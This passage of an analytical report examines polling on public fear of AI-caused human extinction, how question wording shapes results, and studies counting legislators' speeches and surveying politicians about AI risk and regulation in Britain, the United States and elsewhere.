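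The committee never finished studying the bill, which died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, and it made no recommendation on Bengio's warning. The delay had little to do with existential risk, since the bill combined AI with a long and disputed reform of privacy law. That June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

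By the time of the Shenzhen summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was calling the lack of global rules for AI an enormous risk and asking for an international framework, SITA reports. Canada still had no general AI law.

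## What the public thinks, and how far politicians follow it

In March 2016, the month a Commons committee opened its inquiry into robotics and AI, the British Science Association published a YouGov poll on the subject. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 60 per cent of the British public thought robots and AI programs would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36 per cent believed AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, a view the committee's witnesses would soon dismiss.

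Lord Willetts, who chaired the association, said that "the public's fears need to be listened to", according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*. He too then turned from survival to employment, saying that the greater problem was AI's inability to fill vacant jobs quickly enough.

The same year, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick up to three of the most likely. Only 5 per cent picked robots or AI. This is compatible with the 36 per cent, because someone can think AI threatens humanity and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction. But either figure alone would have given a minister a very poor idea of what the public thought.

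### How the answers have changed

Most surveys on AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and Our World in Data notes that comparable figures over a long period are rare. But YouGov has repeated two questions about extinction.

The share of people picking AI from YouGov's British list rose from 7 per cent in February 2022 to 17 per cent in June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*, 2023). AI was the only cause on the list to gain over that period, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38) and pandemics (29). The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose faster, from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 in 2022 and 64 in 2023. When YouGov (2025) put the list to 1,128 American citizens in August 2025, 16 per cent picked AI.

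The other is an American question about how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first results, from five days after the pause letter. YouGov asked again that November, and MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024.

| Date | US adults in the sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
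|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

YouGov ran the second April poll because critics thought the first had frightened people before asking them about extinction. Just before that question, the first poll had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one quoting the letter to the end, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other threats. The result was the same, so the order of the questions probably did not produce the 46 per cent.

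YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again between March and the summer of 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45 to 44 per cent.

### Why the results differ so much

Pollsters have reported figures for fear of extinction that range from 9 per cent to more than 70, depending mainly on what they asked.

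The highest figures come from questions about what AI could do one day, which are easy to agree with because they ask only about a possibility. In August 2023 YouGov found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In December 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,287 British adults and found that 75 per cent were concerned that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival".

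The figures are much lower when people are asked how likely extinction is by a given date. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Nine per cent thought it likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50.

Naming a particular cause also raises concern. In YouGov's second April poll, 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66 per cent were concerned about extinction through nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent if read as forecasts, since extinction through nuclear weapons cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause. People find the danger easier to take seriously when they can picture a cause, such as a bomb or a robot.

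A poll that offers a middle answer may find no majority for either side. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. According to AI Impacts, 18 per cent were more excited than concerned, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 45 per cent were equally excited and concerned. If Pew had made that last group choose, it could have reported a majority for concern, or just possibly for excitement.

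Whether a poll shows a majority sometimes depends on which answers are added together. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13 to 15 September 2026, during the warnings from Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity. Without the "moderate" answers the total is 37 per cent, and it is not known whether the people who chose "moderate" meant a 40 per cent chance or a 2 per cent chance.

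People also answer differently when a question spells out what caution might require them to give up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, 73 per cent said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent said the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Public First put the choice more bluntly in France, where it asked 2,094 adults whether they would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer AI. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 43 per cent would and 40 per cent would not. About 53 per cent of British and Canadian respondents would accept falling behind. National differences must explain part of the gap between these results and the American one,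 but safety is surely more popular when it seems to require no sacrifice.

### A majority for a halt and a majority against one

Polls available to American senators in September 2026 gave conflicting results on whether the public wanted to halt advanced AI. In one, two thirds of voters wanted a halt, while in another most people did not.

The first poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63 per cent of Republicans supported the bill. Quinnipiac instead offered four options for what AI companies should do, including slowing down.

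| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose the bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First | Pause more advanced models or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is slowing down good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

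If everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also support the bill, they account for 30 of the 68 points of support. The other 38 must come from people who would prefer something milder, presumably most of those who wanted to slow down. They chose a halt when Data for Progress offered only a halt or nothing. This arithmetic is rough, because the two polls had different samples and the bill has two parts. But YouGov's poll of 2,051 adults for CBS, taken on 16 to 18 September, supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises the finding as a wish to slow development but not to stop it.

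Adding arguments to a question seems to change the answers much less than adding options does. In April 2023 YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause. When the question included no arguments, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it. When it quoted the pause letter, the figures were 61 and 19. When it quoted both the letter and its critics, who said a pause would threaten enormous benefits, they were 60 and 20.

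The British figures are ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026 Opinium found that 37 per cent of British adults wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. A supporter of Alex Sobel's bill could add these together to get 55 per cent, while an opponent could say that only 18 per cent wanted to stop. Neither figure measures support for the bill, which would not stop all AI.

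In a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Fewer might support a criminal law against it.

### Belief, regulation and salience

People may believe that AI could end humanity and want the government to regulate it, but still base their vote on food prices. Politicians and campaigners often treat belief in the risk and support for regulation as evidence of salience, the weight people give an issue compared with others.

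Support for regulating AI is high, and it predates the warnings of 2023. In 2022, MITRE and Harris surveyed 2,050 Americans and found that 82 per cent thought AI should be regulated. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens whether AI should be more or less regulated. Forty-eight per cent said much more, 27 per cent somewhat more, and 4 per cent less. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the companies down. In Britain, Opinium found that 69 per cent wanted more regulation and 6 per cent wanted less.

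People want rules about AI because they worry about fraud, privacy, children and jobs, as well as extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. A government could therefore satisfy much of the demand for rules with laws against misuse that did nothing about loss of control.

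There is less evidence on salience, but it suggests that most people are not thinking about extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 per cent said they worried little or not at all about AI's effects in daily life. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what came to mind first about AI, 17 per cent mentioned something apocalyptic and 52 per cent mentioned everyday effects, such as effects on jobs and society. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction also worried more about immediate harms.

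The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate everything as very important, so politicians can't tell from this result whether voters would put AI ahead of prices or health care.

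Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the poll, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job. He imagined self-driving trucks "running up and down I-35" all day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

Even the fear that AI will take jobs is partly a fear for other people's jobs. In YouGov's spring poll, 64 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in America, but only 36 per cent of those in work were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

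People's behaviour may be a better guide to how much the issue matters to them. Almost a quarter of British adults told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the September warnings, and the vast majority of them said they had cut back rather than stopped. People often exaggerate such changes. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported the following month that half the population still used AI every week.

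### Who worries

Age makes the most consistent difference. An early American poll, YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, found that 38 per cent of people under 30 thought AI would put human life at risk, against 17 per cent of those over 65. In April 2023, 60 per cent of under-30s were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 30 per cent of those 65 and over. In August 2025, 21 per cent of the younger group picked AI from the list of causes, against 11 per cent of the older group. The questions differed, but each time the younger group was about twice as likely to worry.

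This is not because young people dislike AI. In Britain, ONS (2026) found that 47 per cent of people aged 16 to 29 expected AI to benefit them, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 70 and over. Perhaps young people expect AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad. Using AI does not seem to reduce concern either. In April 2023, 63 per cent of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did, though part of that gap must be due to age.

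Women are less enthusiastic about AI than men, but it is not clear that they are more afraid of extinction. The ONS found that 31 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men expected to benefit from AI. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which women were more negative than men about what AI would do for humanity. In France, 50 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women would take risks to stay in the AI race. But in 2025, 16 per cent of American men and 17 per cent of American women picked AI as a cause of extinction.

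Party used to make hardly any difference to how worried Americans were about AI. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, and that demographic factors together explained only 8 per cent of the variation. A year later, there was a clear gap between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. However, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to hold the most fearful view. In Public First's poll, 17 per cent of each group thought AI would almost certainly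 destroy humanity.

It is hard to compare the public's views with those of AI experts, because researchers are usually asked for a probability, while the public usually chooses between verbal descriptions. A researcher who sees at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, as half of the leading ones did by Lord St John's account, might choose "moderate" or "significant" in Public First's poll, as many members of the public did. In early 2026 YouGov asked the related question of whether people were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Forty-three per cent of those who had worked in the technology industry said they were, compared with 41 per cent of the public as a whole. Most technology workers are not AI researchers, but the result does not suggest that inside knowledge reduces concern.

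### Whether politicians respond

Politicians sometimes mention public fear as a reason to act. After the 2023 statement on extinction, Rishi Sunak said that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted them to be reassured. But YouGov's poll on contingency plans came out after he spoke, so he and the public were probably both reacting to the same statement. That summer, Richard Blumenthal spoke of hearing the word "scary" at home, which is one of the few direct signs of constituents influencing a legislator on this subject.

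The American bill to ban superintelligence came before the poll that found 68 per cent support for it, so the poll cannot have prompted the bill, though it gave Sanders a useful argument. He has complained that the public has had "virtually no input" into the development of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

In late September, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. His own voters favoured a pause by 44 per cent to 40. Six weeks later, just after the midterms, he softened his language about guardrails, but he had hardened it again by 19 November, so any effect of public opinion on his position was brief.

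There is more evidence of politicians acting independently of public opinion. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025. The following spring, YouGov found that 40 per cent of Americans opposed the federal government blocking such laws, 31 per cent supported it and 30 per cent were unsure. That uncertainty may be why the order carried little political risk for him. In Britain, most people wanted plans for threats from AI in 2023, but Labour's promised AI bill had still not appeared in late 2026. Andy Burnham changed his tone on AI after a cyberattack and a letter from the AI Security Institute.

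When politicians explain why they took up existential risk, they usually credit a scientist, a book or an insider. Lord Fairfax had read an astrophysicist's work, and Governor Hickenlooper had listened to Musk. According to Clubic, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2026 that if the people developing the technology were clear about the problem, politicians should be too. She cited the companies rather than public opinion in France, Germany and Spain.

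Another response is to try to change the public's mind. In September 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, said Britain would not become an AI superpower unless the government built "broad public trust in the technology" (Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*). The academic study *Scary Robots* also treated public perceptions as a problem, citing the Lords' view in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Trying to correct the public is fair when people are wrong about what a chatbot can do, but less fair when they agree with a large share of the researchers.

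American politicians also have little to gain from following public opinion on AI as long as voters see little difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A voter who cares a great deal about superintelligence has no obvious party to reward, though the first party to take the issue seriously might win such voters.

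### Does the public lead, or follow the news?

The evidence that the public leads politicians is strongest on regulation. Americans wanted AI regulated in 2022, before most politicians had thought about it, and they still did in 2026. A third of Britons took AI's threat to humanity seriously in 2016, when ministers and many scientists regarded it as science fiction. Britons' worry also persisted after YouGov changed its questions in 2023, which makes it less likely that the worry was a passing mood or an effect of the wording.

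The case that public opinion is shallow rests on evidence about extinction in particular. Concern rose after the pause letter, fell to 36 per cent when extinction was less in the news, and rose again as warnings returned. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry within days of the September warnings. Many people have no settled view. When King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026, between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each of its general questions about AI. The recent split between liberals and conservatives also looks like people taking cues from their own side, now that Sanders wants a ban and Trump has called the danger a hoax.

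Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo how likely various futures were. Android Central (2025) reported that most thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but that 61 per cent thought it likely AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least one in ten must have said both. These respondents may have been thinking of weapons, since people could use AI to destroy humanity even if it were less intelligent than they are. More probably, many of them had never considered the two questions together.

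American opinion of AI seems to have changed only slightly after the warnings of September 2026, even though 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, and Quinnipiac found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. These questions are about AI in general, however, and fear of extinction may have changed more, as it had among liberals.

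Politicians can probably count on lasting public support for regulating AI, but much less on lasting fear of extinction. Neither has decided many votes yet, though that could change suddenly. In a discussion at the American magazine The Argument, the magazine's director of political data compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter that much to voters, and worried that the answer was "a crisis".

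## What counts of speeches and surveys of legislators show

Memorable exchanges, such as a minister answering a question about extinction by talking about skills, may not be typical. To find out what legislators usually say and think about AI, researchers have counted speeches and sent out questionnaires. They have good evidence on how parliaments discuss AI and jobs, but very little on how they discuss extinction.

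### A million and a half speeches

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches that legislators and ministers gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Britain, the United States, India, Kenya and Taiwan. The paper leaves out procedural remarks and anything said by the chair.

To find relevant speeches, the researchers first searched in each parliament's languages for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms, which returned 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any they had missed. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check whether each speech linked the technology to work. It classified 5,317 as making that link. Of these, 3,076 did so directly, for example by discussing wages or layoffs, and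 the rest did so more loosely, for example through productivity.

The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker proposed. It was not given the speaker's party.

To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed with it about their relevance in 97.8 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.947. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679, which is still respectable. The model also did well at identifying threats, opportunities and responses, scoring between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. These checks are a good reason to trust the model's classifications, but they do not test whether the word search missed speeches.

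### AI and work

By this broad definition, 1.06 per cent of all speeches were about AI in 2023, and 1.70 per cent were in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that mentioned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches, or from about one in 520 to one in 175.

By the same calculation, AI speeches with no link to work also grew, from 0.87 to 1.13 per cent of all speeches. Work therefore took up a larger share of the AI debate, but legislators did not say less about other AI topics. Even in 2026, two thirds of AI speeches did not mention work, so jobs were a smaller part of the debate than the 2016 Commons inquiry might suggest.

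Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent were about enabling and investing in AI, 21.8 per cent about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6 per cent about training. Only 2.3 per cent were about compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours. Political scientists had expected automation to produce demands for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost out because of AI so far to form a constituency.

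Most of the "regulation" here had little to do with controlling superintelligence. The largest share, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative workers, 27.2 per cent safeguards against job losses, and 13.0 per cent matters such as management by algorithm and human oversight.

Party families differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but a lot in what they said about it.

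| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Enabling and investing |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right | An opportunity in 80–86%, a threat in about a third | Enabling and investing |

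These percentages are estimates that adjust for differences between countries and years, and they exclude speeches with no clear view. Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as other parties on the right do. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. Opposition parties tended to call AI a threat and to favour regulation. Labour fits this pattern, since it promised binding rules in opposition and put more effort into growth in office. But the study compares parties in and out of power, so it cannot show that taking office changes a party's position.

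### Where extinction would be in the data

The study identifies speeches about work but not speeches about extinction. A speech about human extinction that never mentioned work would be among the 14,094 that the model set aside, along with speeches on deepfakes, drones and other topics that matched the search. Nobody has reported how many of those 14,094 speeches discuss extinction.

The study also leaves out the places where legislators have discussed extinction most. It covers only floor debates in lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, so it excludes the House of Lords debates on superintelligence and all committee hearings. The period it covers ends before the incidents of summer 2026 and Alex Sobel's bill.

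The study also does not test whether warnings changed what legislators said. Its data begin only three months before the pause letter, which is too short a period to show what was normal beforehand. GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter, so a later rise in speeches could be a response to the warning, the product or the news about both. The growing attention to jobs might also reflect the spread of AI at work. To show that alarm about extinction turned into a discussion of jobs, someone would have to follow individual exchanges from question to answer, which this study does not do.

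### Earlier counts and a close reading

Older counts are cruder because they don't distinguish a speech about extinction from one about faster tax returns, but they can show when AI became a subject of debate. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* tracked mentions of AI and machine learning in three legislatures from 2011 to 2020. In 2020 mentions kept rising in the US Congress and the UK Parliament but fell in Canada's. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* found a peak in British debates in 2018, when the Lords committee on AI reported and the government agreed a £1 billion deal for the industry.

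Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, instead closely analysed six hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead. The senators left out some of the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

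Leach argues that the belief that AI is unstoppable led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. This helps explain how a legislator can accept the warning and still reject the remedy, as Baroness Neville-Jones did in the Lords. Leach goes too far when she says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to limit the companies' power, since Altman proposed licences and Blumenthal wanted a new agency. She also chose examples to illustrate her themes and did not count them, so her analysis cannot show how common these ideas were.

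### Swedish politicians and the professors

A Swedish study counted discussions of existential risk in newspapers, not in parliament. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided these 74 between them and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a long-term (hypothetical or existential) risk, a short-term risk or no risk.

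Of the 74 articles, 11 focused on long-term risk, 31 on short-term risk and 32 on neither. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Politicians wrote 14 articles, none of which was about long-term risk and most of which did not focus on risk. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term ones.

These numbers are small. If politicians had been as likely as anyone else to write about long-term risk, they would have been expected to produce about two such articles, with roughly a one in 12 chance of producing none. The study's table also has columns that do not add up, and it classifies only 12 of the 14 articles by politicians. The academic warnings came from a small group too. One mathematician wrote four of them, and no computer scientist wrote any. One of the study's co-authors, a computer scientist, had published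 an article with a headline about AI scaremongering hiding the real problems, and a colleague coded that article.

In the Commons hearings of 2016, by contrast, politicians raised the danger themselves. Politicians may well prefer to leave articles about extinction to professors, because anyone who signs one has to defend it, whereas an MP who asks a witness about Skynet risks only a moment's embarrassment.

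### Asking legislators directly

Surveys could reveal what legislators think but do not say in public. The published ones have mostly asked about other things.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021. They asked, among other things, whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks and how to balance ethics and human rights against innovation. They got replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole apart from having slightly more Republicans, but people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

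The researchers also studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They concluded that early laws won support from both parties partly through "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area gives it the best chance. ControlAI's appeal to national security in Sobel's bill is a similar tactic.

YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Of these, 44 per cent were optimistic about AI and only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. With a sample of that size, either figure could be wrong by eight or nine points. The subjects listed are jobs, fairness, the speed of development, the competence of regulators and particular uses of AI. The survey ended the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, slightly too early to measure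 the reaction.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials, one of 524 officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37 to 22 per cent.

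ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023 may both have contributed to this, but the survey cannot separate their influence. Its questions about particular effects covered subjects such as surveillance, jobs and war between great powers, so an official who feared extinction could express this only as a negative view of the century. More than half of the officials also said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

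One American survey did ask about losing control of AI, although it was not a survey of legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports the views of 111 current and former national security officials and other specialists (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The survey closed before the summer's incidents became known.

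The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the 111 respondents cannot represent a whole profession. But the Institute for Security and Technology also noticed that respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation anonymously, while few people in the field called for it publicly. If legislators also hold back in public, a count of their speeches will underestimate how worried they are.

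### Counting the worried

The closest thing to a count of concern about extinction in Congress is an amateur one in the blog post *What Washington Says About AGI*. Its author used one language model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. The author judged that roughly 20 members took artificial general intelligence seriously, and the post names 21, about 4 per cent of Congress.

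Of those 21, the post describes 11 as mostly or clearly concerned about safety: eight Democrats, two Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Another seven, six of them Republicans, were mainly worried about losing a race to China. Believing that general AI is coming can therefore make a politician want to either slow its development or speed it up.

Three of the most concerned members had some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at age 75. Beyer said he did not want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

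The author checked some of the quotations and found them reliable apart from a minor mistake, but warned that the scores were noisy. A reader who works in politics added that members sometimes express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill on it.

In Britain, ControlAI has counted its supporters among politicians by asking for signatures. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that it had 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 members of the Commons and Lords, about 6 per cent of the two Houses. The others sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after one. The article acknowledges a conflict of interest, since it was written by members of a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found.

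Politicians who sign the statement do not necessarily expect extinction. It reports that scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, but its own claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls only for the binding regulation that Labour had already promised. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who refuse. The figures are decent evidence that many politicians will support action once someone explains the argument to them, but they do not show what the rest of Parliament thinks.

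*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes some of the early meetings, which García Martínez held as a ControlAI adviser. Just over a third of the politicians were MPs, and a similar share were peers. She aimed to inform and persuade them, so the meetings are a poor substitute for neutral interviews.

Ministers hear much more from the industry than from others. lgonza counted 314 meetings about AI at the technology department in official disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025. Industry representatives outnumbered others in those meetings by almost nine to one. Some of the meetings may have been about safety, but the imbalance could help explain why governing parties talk so much about opportunity.

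### The count nobody has made

There seems to be no published count of how often legislators mention extinction or superintelligence in Hansard, the Congressional Record or any other parliament's proceedings, let alone of the replies they get. Chueri and Törnberg's method could produce one, with some changes:

1. Start in 2014, and include upper houses and committee hearings.
2. Search for extinction, loss of control and superintelligence, and also for the Terminator and Skynet, since politicians often raise the danger that way.
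3. Code whether each speaker endorses the warning, dismisses it or just mentions it.
4. Pair each question with its answer, and record whether the answer is about extinction, jobs, ethics, security or something else.
5. Compare the weeks before and after each major warning, using other AI topics as a check on general interest in the technology.

The fourth step would test most directly whether politicians treat a statement about one subject as if it were about another. For example, it would detect the shift when Blumenthal told Altman that Altman might have had jobs in mind, whereas a simple word count would record a mention of both subjects.

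Searching for words alone would also mislead in other ways. It would pick up Kamala Harris's use of "existential" about health cover but miss speeches that, like Sobel's bill, avoid the word "extinction". In American records, "super intelligence" has been almost useless as a search term since Trump's order of September 2026.

Speeches that mention extinction may also be rare. If one in 100 of the 19,411 AI speeches did, there would be 194, or about six per parliament over more than three years. That would be too few to compare parties within most countries, so researchers would do better to start with the UK Parliament and the US Congress.

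A survey could fill the rest of the gap by asking legislators, anonymously, how likely they think an existential catastrophe is and what they would give up to reduce the risk. Half of them, chosen at random, could read a warning from scientists first, which would show whether such warnings change their answers. Getting replies is difficult. At Jacobson and colleagues' response rate, a survey of Congress would get replies from about ten members, so YouGov's survey of 108 MPs is a better model.
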